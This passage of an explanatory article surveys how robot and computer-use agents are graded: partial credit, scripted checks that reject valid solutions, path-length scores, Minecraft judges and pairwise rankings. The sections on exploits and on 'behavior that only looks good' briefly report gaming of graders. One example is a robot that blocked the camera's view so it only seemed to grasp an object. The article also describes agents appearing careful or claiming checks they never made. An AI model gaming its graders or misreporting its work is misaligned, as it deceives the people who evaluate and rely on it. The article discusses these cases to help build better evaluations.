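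Deng and colleagues publish the score of every rollout on their real robot, so readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves. They compared a standard policy with several versions that first rotate the camera image to a common orientation. Over three tasks with ten rollouts each, the best version averaged 93.2% in partial credit and the standard policy 78.7%. The gap of 14.5 points has a standard error of 6.4, which gives an interval of roughly 2 to 27 points. The success rates were 83.3% and 63.3%, a gap of 20 points with an interval of about −2 to 42. Partial credit therefore gives somewhat stronger evidence of an improvement here, but only an improvement in the weighted score.

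These intervals apply only to those three tasks. To make a claim about similar tasks in general, researchers should treat the tasks as the sample, calculating the gap for each task and using the same formula with tasks in place of rollouts. The gaps were 19, 7.5 and 17 points, and the interval for their average is about −1 to 30. More rollouts of the same three tasks would barely narrow this interval if the true gap differs from task to task.

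Across 30 tasks in Yakefu and colleagues' results, π0.5 led π0 by 14.7 points in progress score (standard error over tasks 4.5) and by 15.3 points in success rate (standard error 4.3). Both measures support the lead about equally well, so partial credit does not always make a comparison more precise.

Another method is to resample the data many times and see how much the score varies. Each resample has to draw whole rollouts or whole tasks, because drawing individual subtasks would lose the dependence between them. Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, did this for a language model controlling simulated robots. The model scored 34.59 overall across 50 rollouts of each of 54 task variants. When they repeatedly drew six rollouts per variant, 95% of the scores fell between 30.65 and 38.51.

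That range helps in judging Yuan and colleagues' main result, which also used six rollouts per task, though in a slightly different setup. The open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 31.39 with their control software, while GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 with another team's software. Chance could easily produce that 2.4-point gap. With the same software as Qwen, GPT-6 Astra scored 51.90, and its lead of about 20 points is far too large to be due to chance.

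Even rollouts are not always independent. Yakefu and colleagues point out that real-robot tests share influences such as the time of day. If one policy runs in the morning and another in the afternoon, the standard error won't account for the change in light. To compare policies, they propose having a tester set up the scene and a computer pick a policy at random, without telling the tester which one is running. Changes in the room then affect all the policies about equally.

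### Partial credit or full success only

Partial credit is useful because it distinguishes between failed attempts, which a success rate counts as the same. *RoboGrade* (2026), a benchmark that rates execution quality as well as success, covers about 2,300 recordings of real robots. In 61.2% of the failed attempts, the robot made partial progress. On six of the 30 Table30 tasks, neither π0 nor π0.5 succeeded once, but their progress scores differed by up to 39 points.

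The software results show the same pattern. Ten of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested had no perfect score on any task, so a strict success rate would rank all ten equal. Of the 782 runs, 50 reached the 0.95 threshold and another 90 scored at least 0.75. The researchers expect such near misses to reveal progress before success rates do, which is plausible, but they did not test this by following models over time. The BEHAVIOR Challenge organizers likewise rank by Q-score because they consider it smoother and more reliable than a success rate.

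Some of these finer distinctions may be noise. Li and colleagues use average scores of 0.27 to 0.32 to rank models that each solved one task. Each model attempted each task once. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, which is plausible given the wide spread of results, the standard error over 46 tasks is about 0.04. In that case, ranking these models by average score is only slightly better than leaving them tied.

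The argument for counting only full success is that a partly completed task doesn't give the person what they wanted. A robot that completes three quarters of a drink delivery leaves the person without a drink and, in policy B's case, with a can on the floor. Adding up partial credit treats ten such rollouts as worth more than four delivered drinks, which few customers would accept. Yuan and colleagues caution that the total score from their real-robot rubric is not the fraction of rollouts completed, since a robot can earn points for grasping an object and then fail to insert it.

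Full success also leaves designers less room to influence the result. They can't change it by splitting the first stage into three, and a team can't improve it by perfecting the approach to the fridge. Designers must still decide what success includes. Yakefu and colleagues let a robot pass without returning its arm, while Deng and colleagues fail one that completes the task but hits another object.

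A buyer choosing a robot to work unattended should compare success rates and choose policy A. A research team looking for a starting point may reasonably prefer policy B, which needs to learn only one more stage. Neither needs a single average that combines success rate with partial progress.

*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robots, reports the shares of rollouts that reached 25%, 50% and 75% progress beside the success rate. For the invented policies, with equal credit for each stage, these figures would be:

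| | 25% progress | 50% progress | 75% progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Policy B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Averaging each row gives the policy's equal-fractions score, 0.40 or 0.75. The separate columns also show that A fails at the start and B at the end.

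## Grading agents that take different valid routes

These scoring rules all take the grader's decisions as given. Those decisions are hardest when an agent does something the designer did not foresee, because the grader must then work out whether the agent found another way to do the task or failed.

### Three kinds of grader

Some graders compare the agent's actions with a reference trajectory, usually a human demonstration or a solution the designer wrote. Others, such as BEHAVIOR's, ignore the actions and check the state of the world. A third kind, a person or a model, reviews the trajectory and judges whether the agent's approach was sound.

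Suppose the reference for the cold-drink task is a demonstration in which a robot takes a can of lemonade from the fridge and sets it on the desk. The state check requires a can below 10 degrees on the desk, and the judge watches a video. The three graders would probably decide as follows.

| What the robot does | Reference match | State check | Judge with a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the demonstration | Pass | Pass | Pass |
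| Asks the person what they would like, then follows the demonstration | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Sets a glass of iced water on the desk | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Follows the demonstration but knocks over a lamp on the way | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Follows the demonstration with a can that went into the fridge a minute ago | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Only the first three of the five rollouts would satisfy the person. The reference match grades only the first one correctly. The judge grades four correctly, but a video doesn't show that the can is warm.

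A designer can make reference matching more tolerant by ignoring extra steps, which would fix the second row, or by storing several routes. *DetourBench* (2026), a paper on how directly agents reach their goals, describes an earlier benchmark, CORE, that stores a manually verified set of acceptable routes for each task. Storing every route works when there are only a few, but a robot can put away 13 toys, as in Figure's home trials, in more than six billion equally good orders.

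### False negatives in computer-use benchmarks

Much of the evidence on wrongly rejected solutions comes from computer-use agents, models that operate websites and desktop programs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every trajectory with its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the trajectories, including all the ones the models disagreed on.

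The researchers concluded that 16 of the 150 trajectories (10.7%) were valid solutions. These came from three of the five benchmarks. Another seven trajectories (4.7%) came from broken tasks, such as a request for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures audited | Valid solutions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 |
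| OSWorld-Verified | Final state of the computer and its programs | 57 | 8 |
| VisualWebArena | Answers, web addresses, page contents and images | 23 | 3 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business database | 24 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answers found on the open web | 23 | 0 |

In one WebArena task, the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. WorkArena may have done better because a database field leaves less room for different right answers. But with about 23 failures for most benchmarks, the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

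The overall figure is also less certain than it looks, because the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 trajectories that all of them labelled, the share of wrong verdicts (valid solutions and broken tasks together) ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit gives no estimate of how often these benchmarks pass a bad solution.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines both false passes and false failures on OSWorld-Verified. The benchmark's scripts passed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 55.9% of 361 tasks, and two reviewers found no mistakes among those passes. Among the recorded failures, one reviewer found 37 valid solutions and the other found 35. They agreed on 34, roughly one in five of the failures. Counting those 34 as successes would raise Claude's success rate to about 65%.

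Cui and colleagues give three causes:

- The script accepts only one way of doing the task. An agent that had to change Chrome's language to Korean did so with a typed command instead of the settings menu, and failed.
- The script's list of acceptable answers is incomplete. An agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepted "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg" but not that.
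- The instruction is ambiguous. An agent had to add a column to a table with columns A and B. It used column D, and the script looked only at column C.

Only the first of these is about the route. In the other two, the agent reached an end state that the designer had not listed, and BEHAVIOR's goal conditions can miss end states in the same way.

These errors affect some agents more than others. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent with a scripted success rate of 22.4%, the published precision and recall figures imply that the scripts rejected 21% to 27% of its valid solutions, compared with 14% of Claude's. Claude was still clearly better after the correction, but the correction could have reversed the ranking of two agents with closer scores.

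### How far the evidence carries over to robots

The same cause applies to embodied tasks, at least in simulators, where a program compares the final state with a list that somebody wrote in advance. A check for a can on the desk rejects iced water for the same reason that the mountain script rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg". The rates don't transfer, though, since a robot that tidies a room has no file to misname.

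The share of failures that are false negatives also depends on how capable the agent is, because an agent that seldom finishes a task produces few valid solutions for the grader to reject. The best success rate in the BEHAVIOR Challenge rose steeply between 2025 and 2026, so valid but unforeseen solutions could now make up a larger share of the failures there. Policies that learn from demonstrations may also stray from the expected route less often than language models that can type any command.

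A person grading a physical robot can recognize a solution that the designer missed, which makes some false negatives less likely than with a script. This does not help if the tester has to apply a narrow written criterion literally.

Measuring the problem in robotics requires good recordings. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, one of their two model reviewers found 8 valid solutions among the failures instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Nobody can audit a robot benchmark that stores only the final score, and video alone may miss facts such as the temperature of a drink.

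### OSWorld 2.0's unordered checkpoints

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) presents a successor to OSWorld with 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and a new email changes the task halfway through.

The grader checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The agent can satisfy them in any order, so the designers don't need to list the possible routes. Most checks are programs that inspect files and records. Models use yes-or-no checklists to judge matters such as whether an email is appropriate, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score.

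Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the partial credit and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. A gap this large is normal for long tasks, but faulty checks would widen it. Suppose each of 27 checks independently had a 1% chance of rejecting correct work. An agent that did everything right would lose only 1% of its partial credit on average, but 24% of its rollouts ($1 - 0.99^{27}$) would not count as fully complete. Splitting a task into more checks therefore makes partial credit finer but also makes the strict success rate more vulnerable to false negatives.

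The designers tried to find these errors before release. A coding agent wrote tests for the scoring program, two people completed each task, and several leading models attempted it. The models' attempts were useful because they included solutions the task's author had not thought of. The designers then looked for correct work that scored too low and for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked.

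Fixing one of these errors can cause the other, since a looser check accepts more bad solutions as well as more good ones. The designers loosened the check where the range of valid results was limited. Otherwise, they made the instruction more specific or removed the task. These changes improve the grading but make the benchmark less open-ended, because the tasks with the widest range of acceptable results are the most likely to be removed.

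### DynSTEER's majority of plans

Unordered checkpoints suit a final state, but some tasks need credit for steps along the way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, try to find steps that do not depend on one particular route. They don't compare the agent with several reference trajectories. They use several plans to build a single dependency graph, as follows:

1. A language model that has not seen a reference solution writes about six plans for the task, using different strategies.
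2. A program discards plans that contain circular dependencies or call tools that don't exist.
3. The program keeps each milestone that appears in more than half of the remaining plans, and keeps the ordering rules in the same way.
4. During the rollout, the agent gets credit for a milestone only after it has completed that milestone's prerequisites.

The graph leaves out steps that only one or two plans need, so it is more tolerant than a single reference. But a step that most plans share may still be unnecessary. If four of six plans for the cold drink open the fridge and two use tap water and ice from a separate freezer, "open the fridge" becomes a milestone, and an agent that follows either of the other two plans loses credit even though its route works. Requiring all six plans to agree would remove this milestone, but a single bad plan could then remove a necessary step. EmbodiedLab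 avoided the problem by working out what any method would need.

Shi and colleagues tested their method on software tasks. In ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as sending messages and managing calendars, the generated graphs included 81.9% of the tool operations in graphs made by experts, and 84.0% of the generated operations also appeared in the experts' graphs. This is a respectable match, but the experts had not required about one in six of the generated operations.

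The method can also stop a rollout early, for example after 16 observations in a row without a new milestone becoming available. This saves computing time when the agent is stuck. But the rule would also stop an agent that is making good progress on a route outside the graph, turning a grading error into a real failure. On a physical robot, it would be safer to flag such a rollout for a person to review.

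### Judging whether a plan is sound

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognize a good plan that differs from the reference. The plans are for tasks that use software tools, such as splitting a restaurant bill or researching a company. The judge sees a reference solution but is told to treat it as one valid approach and to look for real defects, such as a step that uses information the agent doesn't have yet.

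People labelled 54 plans as correct but different from the reference, and 213 as correct and similar to it. The table shows how often three model judges agreed that these plans were correct.

| Judge | Different from the reference (54 plans) | Similar to the reference (213 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 90.1% |

Gemini was the most accurate judge over all 720 plans in the wider test, so the researchers made it their main grader. It wrongly rejected four of the unusual plans (7%) and four of the conventional ones (2%). The difference could reflect a mild bias towards the reference, but four errors in each group are too few to be sure, and GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern.

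Accepting invalid plans was a bigger problem. The published figures for all 720 plans imply that Gemini, when given the reference solution, rejected 12 of 413 valid plans (3%) and accepted 44 of 307 invalid ones (14%). Without the reference solution, it rejected 42 valid plans (10%) and accepted 96 invalid ones (31%). A reference solution is useful even when plans do not have to match it, because it shows the judge what a complete answer involves.

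These errors are the opposite of those made by the OSWorld-Verified scripts, which rejected valid solutions but passed no bad ones that the reviewers could find. A designer could therefore run a strict script first and have a judge review only the rollouts that the script fails. The judge could then pass valid solutions that the script didn't anticipate. It would still wrongly pass some failures, so a person should check the rollouts it passes.

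Nobody carried out the plans in the test of judges. A plan to take a can from the fridge may be sound even if the robot's gripper is too wide for the shelf, so agreement on plans is weak evidence that a judge can grade physical execution.

### When a longer route is worse

Two valid routes can differ in quality, and length is the easiest difference to measure. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length (SPL) for agents that navigate through buildings. If $S_i$ is 1 when rollout $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest successful path, and $p_i$ is the length of the agent's path, then over $N$ rollouts

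$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\,\ell_i)}.$$

An agent that succeeds by the shortest path scores 1, one that succeeds but travels twice as far scores 0.5, and one that fails scores 0. ALFRED's path-weighted scores work the same way but replace the shortest path's length with the length of a demonstration, which may not be the shortest route.

Suppose the shortest route for the cold-drink task is 20 metres, and a robot that first goes to ask what the person would like travels 32 metres. Its SPL is 20/32, or 0.625. A robot that wanders into the bedroom for no reason and also travels 32 metres gets the same score. A third robot always guesses lemonade and takes the shortest route, but the person wants something else 30% of the time. Its success rate is 70%, compared with 100% for the robot that asks, but its SPL is higher, at 0.70.

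A longer route is worse when the extra steps take time or cause disturbance and could not have changed what the agent did next. Asking about the drink could have changed which one the robot fetched. Whether asking was worth the 12 metres depends on how likely the guess was to be wrong and how much a wrong drink matters. SPL sets this trade-off by path length, regardless of the person or the task. In this example, asking raises the score only if the guess would be wrong more than 37.5% of the time.

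*DetourBench* deals with part of this problem by including necessary checks in the minimum number of actions. Its tasks are searches through records, such as banking or clinical files, and each access counts as one action. The number of possible states is finite, so a program can search all of them to find the exact minimum, $L$. If an agent needs a piece of evidence to make the decision, the environment requires it to open the record containing it first, so the agent can't get a better score by skipping the evidence and guessing.

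The same search finds $R$, the number of further actions an unfinished run would have needed. If the agent used $C$ actions, its attainment is $L/C$ when it succeeds, and its detour is $(C + R - L)/L$. With a minimum of $L = 12$ actions and a limit of 18, three runs might score as follows.

| Run | Actions used | Actions still needed | Attainment | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds after a few extra steps | 16 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
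| Stops one action short | 11 | 1 | None | 0 |
| Wanders until it reaches the limit | 18 | 9 | None | 1.25 |

SPL would give both of the last two runs a score of zero. *DetourBench* records a wrong decision separately if no further actions could fix it.

Five models each attempted 25 tasks three times. Their success rates ranged from 58.7% to 96.0% and their average attainment from 0.803 to 0.890, but the models ranked differently on the two measures. On eight tasks, every model succeeded every time, yet attainment differed between models by 0.07 to 0.19.

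However, the minimum is based on perfect knowledge. A search program that knows the answer opens the right file first, but an agent facing several similar files may have to open a few, so the paper does not treat every extra action as unreasonable. In one of its experiments, removing a sentence that pointed the agent to a useful view of the records left the minimum unchanged but reduced success by 41 percentage points and added 2.9 irrelevant reads per run.

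A limit on actions can also make an agent fail for taking a long route. *DetourBench* allows 1.5 times the minimum number of actions, and in 95 of the 99 failures on the 25 tasks, the agent ran out, typically about three actions short of the goal. Some of those agents may have used actions on sensible checks. Under the BEHAVIOR Challenge's time limit, a careful robot may likewise fail just because it is slow.

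Exact minimums will be harder to find for physical tasks. A program can calculate the shortest drive through a mapped house, but a robot arm can reach for a can in infinitely many ways, and the shortest movement may pass too close to a glass. Designers can still report time or distance next to the success rate, as the BEHAVIOR Challenge does, without multiplying them into one score.

### Unforeseen solutions and exploits

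An unexpected trajectory may be a valid solution that the designer missed, or an exploit that satisfies the grader without doing what the person asked. The two can look alike in the data. A useful test is whether the person who gave the instruction would accept the result after learning everything the agent did. For example, someone who wanted Chrome in Korean would presumably not mind that the agent typed a command.

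OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes training a robot to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched it on video. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared from that angle to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge, and did not have to prescribe how the robot should grasp.

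Dong and colleagues recommend that graders check everything the task states and nothing else. The agent that typed a command would then not be failed for skipping the settings menu, which the instruction did not mention. The rule would also close a loophole. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks for the shortest walking route and a grader that checks only the stops along the way, so a driving route passes.

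The advice is harder to follow with household instructions, which leave much unsaid. For example, someone who asks for a cold drink doesn't usually add that the robot should not take it from a neighbor's fridge. A grader that checks only the stated request would pass a robot that did so, and a designer who tries to list every unstated condition will miss some. For such tasks, people need to review a sample of the passes as well as a sample of the failures.

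### Behavior that only looks good

The robot hand also illustrates an objection to grading trajectories. A judge who watches how an agent works may reward it for appearing careful or competent, and agents trained on those grades may learn to appear more so. Language models can also do this in words, by saying they have checked something. In Butter-Bench, a judge grading conduct might have given Claude credit for looking carefully at the packages, although the user never got an answer.

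There is weak evidence that an agent's own account can mislead a judge. Cui and colleagues compared a model judge that saw only screenshots with one that also read the agent's text and actions. The extra material reduced agreement with human reviewers from 86.7% to 85.3% for the weaker agent, UI-TARS, but raised it from 83.7% to 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each change amounts to only four or five of the 361 tasks.

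Cui and colleagues' own grader relies less on appearances. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent saw and did, leaving out the agent's stated plans. If that isn't enough, it checks earlier screenshots, then opens programs or runs commands to inspect the computer. It agreed with the human reviewers on about 93% of tasks for both agents. A grader that acts can change what it is checking, so they recommend limiting it to read-only actions.

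The best reply to the objection is to use the trajectory as evidence of what happened and give no points for style. For the cold drink, the tester can measure the can's temperature and ask the person whether the drink is all right, whatever the video seems to show. Conduct should be scored separately only when the person would care about it even if the result were perfect, such as when the robot knocks over a lamp or lies about which rooms it entered. Ignoring the trajectory would remove the incentive to look careful, but it would also hide such problems.

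## Grading tasks with no fixed end state

Checking the final state requires a list of acceptable results, and nobody can write a useful one for an instruction such as "build a house". A cottage, a tower and a cave with a door could all be right, and two houses that meet every condition on a list may still differ greatly in quality. Researchers have tried scoring how well a video of the attempt matches the instruction, having a model write a rubric for each task, and judging which of two attempts is better. Much of this work uses Minecraft, where building is a large part of the game.

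### Matching a video to the instruction

*MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides its Minecraft tasks into two groups. Each "programmatic" task comes with a function that reads the game state and returns 1 or 0. The 1,560 "creative" tasks, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", have no such function. The researchers wrote 216 of the creative tasks, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the other 302 with the language model GPT-3.

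To grade creative tasks, they trained a model called MineCLIP on 640,000 short clips from Minecraft videos, each paired with the words spoken at that moment. It works as follows:

1. One part of the model turns the instruction into a list of numbers.
2. Another part does the same for 16 consecutive frames of what the agent sees.
3. The model computes how closely the two lists match. Training has made this score high for clips and words that belong together and low for mismatched ones.
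4. The attempt counts as a success if the score passes a threshold.

Human judges collected 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories for each of four tasks: finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet. MineCLIP's F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of real successes it passed, was between 97 and 100 out of 100. But a few frames can show any of these tasks, while sixteen frames of a house may show only one wall.

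Fan and colleagues also trained agents to maximize MineCLIP's score on these four tasks, then used MineCLIP to measure how often the agents succeeded. An agent that had learned to fool the model, like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, would have done well on this measure.

MineCLIP did much worse in a broader test. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) evaluated it in *MCU*, a framework for testing Minecraft agents. They used it to pick the better of two recordings of the same task and compared its choices with those of experienced players. Its F1 score averaged 34.6 over five kinds of task and was 45.0 for building, while random guessing would score about 50.

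### A rubric for every task

The graders in MCU are vision-language models. The main one, GPT-4o, both writes the rubric and applies it:

1. GPT-4o receives the name of the task and writes criteria under six headings: task progress, action control, material usage, efficiency, error recognition and creative attempts. The prompt includes sample rubrics to imitate.
2. The agent attempts the task, and the software keeps every 30th frame of the video, or one for every 1.5 seconds of play.
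3. GPT-4o receives these frames with the rubric. Under each heading it lists evidence from the video and then gives a score from 0 (very poor) to 1 (excellent).

On the same test of choosing between two recordings, this method had an average F1 score of 84.0 for task progress, and 85.0 for building tasks. Zheng and colleagues also report 91.5% agreement with people, measured as the average F1 score over the six headings. Both figures leave out pairs that people called a tie or equally bad, so they describe only the clearer cases.

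Leaving out those pairs may have a large effect on the result for creativity. GPT-4o had a perfect F1 score for creativity, but when people and GPT-4o rated single videos, the correlation between their creativity ratings was only 0.63, the lowest of the six. For task progress it was 0.78. The correlation between two people rating the same video was 0.69 for creativity and 0.83 for task progress, so GPT-4o agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. The correlations for creativity are lower mostly because people disagree more about it.

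### Which houses lose points

One of the sample rubrics in the prompt is for building a house. Under task progress, it asks whether the agent built four walls, a roof and a door. Read literally, it would treat these buildings as follows:

| Building | Four walls | Roof | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box with a roof and a door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A-frame cabin whose roof reaches the ground | No, only two | Yes | Yes |
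| Room dug into a hillside, with a door | No, the walls are rock | No, the hill covers it | Yes |
| Tree house entered through a gap in the floor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Solid block of stone with a door on the front | Yes, from outside | Yes, from outside | Yes |

Most people would accept the first four as houses and reject the last. GPT-4o can use its judgment rather than apply the rubric literally, because the rubric has no formula for combining the three items. The number of points the cabin loses therefore depends on how GPT-4o interprets "four walls".

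The separate heading for creativity gives credit for "uniquely shaped rooms" and distinctive furniture. The cabin can gain points for creativity for the same shape that cost it points for progress, while a plain box can get full marks for progress without being original. Averaging the two scores would hide these differences, which are visible when the scores are reported separately.

It is less clear that the creativity score measures creativity. The agent STEVE-1 scored 4.7% for creativity on creative tasks and 7.7% on programmatic ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Its scores under the other five headings were also lower on the creative tasks. Perhaps the agent got less done on those tasks, so the grader had less to reward.

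The error recognition criterion rewards an agent that notices a crooked wall and straightens it, which a check on the finished house would miss. But the instructions for rating a single video tell GPT-4o to give 0 when the agent's behavior does not relate to a rule, so an agent that builds straight walls the first time could score 0 because it has nothing to correct. When GPT-4o compared two agents building a pillar, however, it preferred the one that had made no mistakes. Four agents scored between 9% and 13% for error recognition on the easier version of MCU's standard test. Zheng and colleagues treat such low scores as a weakness of the agents, but the instructions for rating single videos may partly explain them.

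### From choices to ratings

Graders can compare two finished buildings without first defining what counts as a house. In *Creative Agents*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) gave four Minecraft agents 20 building instructions, such as "a huge Minecraft volcano built of ice". They then gave GPT-4V, an earlier vision-language model, the instruction and screenshots of two finished buildings, and it had to choose the better one based on correctness, complexity, visual quality and functionality. Functionality meant having the necessary structures, such as windows and entrances, but the researchers did not list the required parts for each instruction.

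The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Elo is a step-by-step way of fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength $\theta$ and assumes that agent A beats agent B with probability

$$P_{AB} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

After each comparison, A's strength changes by $K(y - P_{AB})$ and B's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, where $y$ is 1 if A won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A lost, and $K$ is a constant that scales the change. An unexpected win therefore changes the strengths more than an expected one.

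Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats C equally often. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, or a 90% chance of winning, even if the two have never been compared. This prediction can fail if C is good at the tasks that A does badly. On the usual Elo scale, odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 191 points.

GPT-4V agreed with the majority of 49 human judges on 62.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If the researchers compared each pair of agents once per instruction, that is 75 of 120 choices, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 71%. I think the method is less reliable for single choices than Zhang and colleagues consider it. GPT-4V and people agreed more closely when they scored each building separately and their scores were averaged over many buildings. Both sets of averages ranked the same two agents first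 and second, but they differed on the order of the other two.

### Comparing real robots

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, used pairwise comparison to rank seven policies for a robot arm. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of arm and followed this procedure:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and does not reveal which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene from whatever objects are available and writes an instruction.
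3. The evaluator runs both policies, one after the other, from closely matched starting positions.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice. The evaluator decides what "better" means.

Because every evaluator invents new tasks, some comparisons are much more informative than others. If a task is trivial or impossible for both policies, it shows little about which is stronger. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the Bradley–Terry model with hidden classes of task:

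$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sum_{t} \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in class $t$, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of that class, and $\psi_{A,t}$ is how much better or worse A does on it than expected from its overall strength. Each term is the probability that A solves the task and B does not. The fitting procedure estimates all these quantities from the preferences, without any description of the tasks. With the default of 60 classes, it fits 420 values of $\psi$ for seven policies to only 612 comparisons. A penalty keeps these values small, but they are poor evidence about what a policy is good at.

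To test the rankings, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts, and the researchers ranked the policies by average progress. The ranking from preferences matched this reference ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. The comparison somewhat favors RoboArena, because its preferences and the reference come from the same scenes and share two sevenths of the rollouts. The result shows only that preferences can recover a ranking by progress, and a simple average of the progress scores from the paired rollouts also did this well.

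Preferences and progress scores disagreed in 11% of the comparisons, often because the evaluator gave both policies the same progress score and still preferred one. In one case, both policies moved a computer mouse as asked, but one dropped it early and had to pick it up again. In another, both took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the one that set it down next to the bowl because this seemed more natural. Many such preferences concern the quality of the movement. When two rollouts were equally successful, *RoboGrade* matched 20% of preferences before it deducted points for poor execution and 70% after.

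### What a comparison leaves out

Pairwise comparison lets an evaluator test a new task within minutes because nobody has to write subtasks for it. It also works for unforeseen solutions. If someone asks for a cold drink, and one robot sets a can on the desk while another hands over a glass of iced water, that person can choose which result they prefer.

As the survey *No Free Checker* (2026) points out, a pairwise comparison gives only a relative judgment, so a win does not show what the winner achieved. In one RoboArena comparison, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver as instructed. The evaluator preferred the one that left the cloth near a banana, because the other had not brought the cloth close to either object. The basic Bradley–Terry model counts this win the same as one between two policies that both finished the task.

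A policy can therefore have a high rating and a low success rate. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems on real robots. The robot that made more progress won each comparison, and a tie counted as half a win. The paper then calculated how each system would score against an average opponent. MolmoAct2 scored between 58% and 77% in six task categories, the best of the five vision-language-action policies in each, but completed between 6% and 13% of the tasks.

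The ratings also depend on what the evaluators value. RoboArena's evaluators praised swift and decisive movements, which would suit a warehouse. Someone who wants a robot to help a frail parent out of a chair might prefer a slower policy. If the next group of evaluators cared more about gentleness, the ranking could change even if the policies stayed the same.

### Telling raters to accept any valid version

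Telling raters what to ignore can help limit the influence of taste. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, tested methods for teaching robots expressive movements, including a sad walk for an ostrich-shaped robot and a handstand for a gorilla-shaped one. These tasks leave the posture, timing and size of the movements open. Each of the 57 participants rated videos for some of the 19 tasks, seeing four anonymous versions of each task in random order. They scored each video from 1 to 5 and could give equal scores.

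Participants were instructed that once a version met the task's requirements, they should not favor it just because it looked closer to a particular motion. After that, differences in score were supposed to reflect smoothness, stability and coordination. A 4 meant the robot had fulfilled the task with minor problems, and a 1 meant it had largely failed or moved very badly.

The researchers' own method, RoboForge, averaged 3.97. A version that never revised its planned motion after training averaged 3.60, and a method that used no planned motion averaged 2.10. Unlike an Elo rating, the 3.97 can be interpreted without reference to other methods, and is close to "fulfilled with minor problems". Movement measurements also favored RoboForge, as the robots' feet slipped less and their joints moved more smoothly.

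All participants read the same instructions, so there is no way to tell from the study whether the warning changed anybody's ratings. Testing that would require a second group that did not see the warning. The single score also combines whether the robot did the task with how well it moved, so a 2 may mean that it did the wrong thing or that it did the right thing clumsily. Asking participants for two separate scores would distinguish these cases with little extra work.

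### Comparison methods in 2026

Pairwise testing of robots has grown quickly. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies with fewer trials, lists 15 policies in RoboArena, up from seven. Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites in six weeks, including homes, libraries and factories. Their evaluators still record which policy they prefer, but the main ranking does not use these preferences. It uses whether each policy completed the task, with

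$$P(\text{policy } p \text{ completes task } t) = \sigma(\theta_p - \beta_t),$$

where $\theta_p$ is the policy's ability and $\beta_t$ the task's difficulty. The evaluator's difficulty rating from 1 to 10 provides a first estimate of $\beta_t$, and the results then adjust it. If both policies succeed, the task was probably easy, and if both fail, it was probably hard. A plain win, loss or tie would not separate these two cases.

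This ties the ranking to completed tasks and makes it depend less on taste. But it again requires a definition of success and, like any success rate, ignores differences between failed attempts.

Vision-language models now also do some of the judging. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses one to compare videos of simulated robots and turns its preferences into a ranking. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which trains models to judge robot videos, instructs the judge to analyze the second video before the first, to counter any bias from their order. The judge may declare a tie only if both robots completed the task to the same degree.

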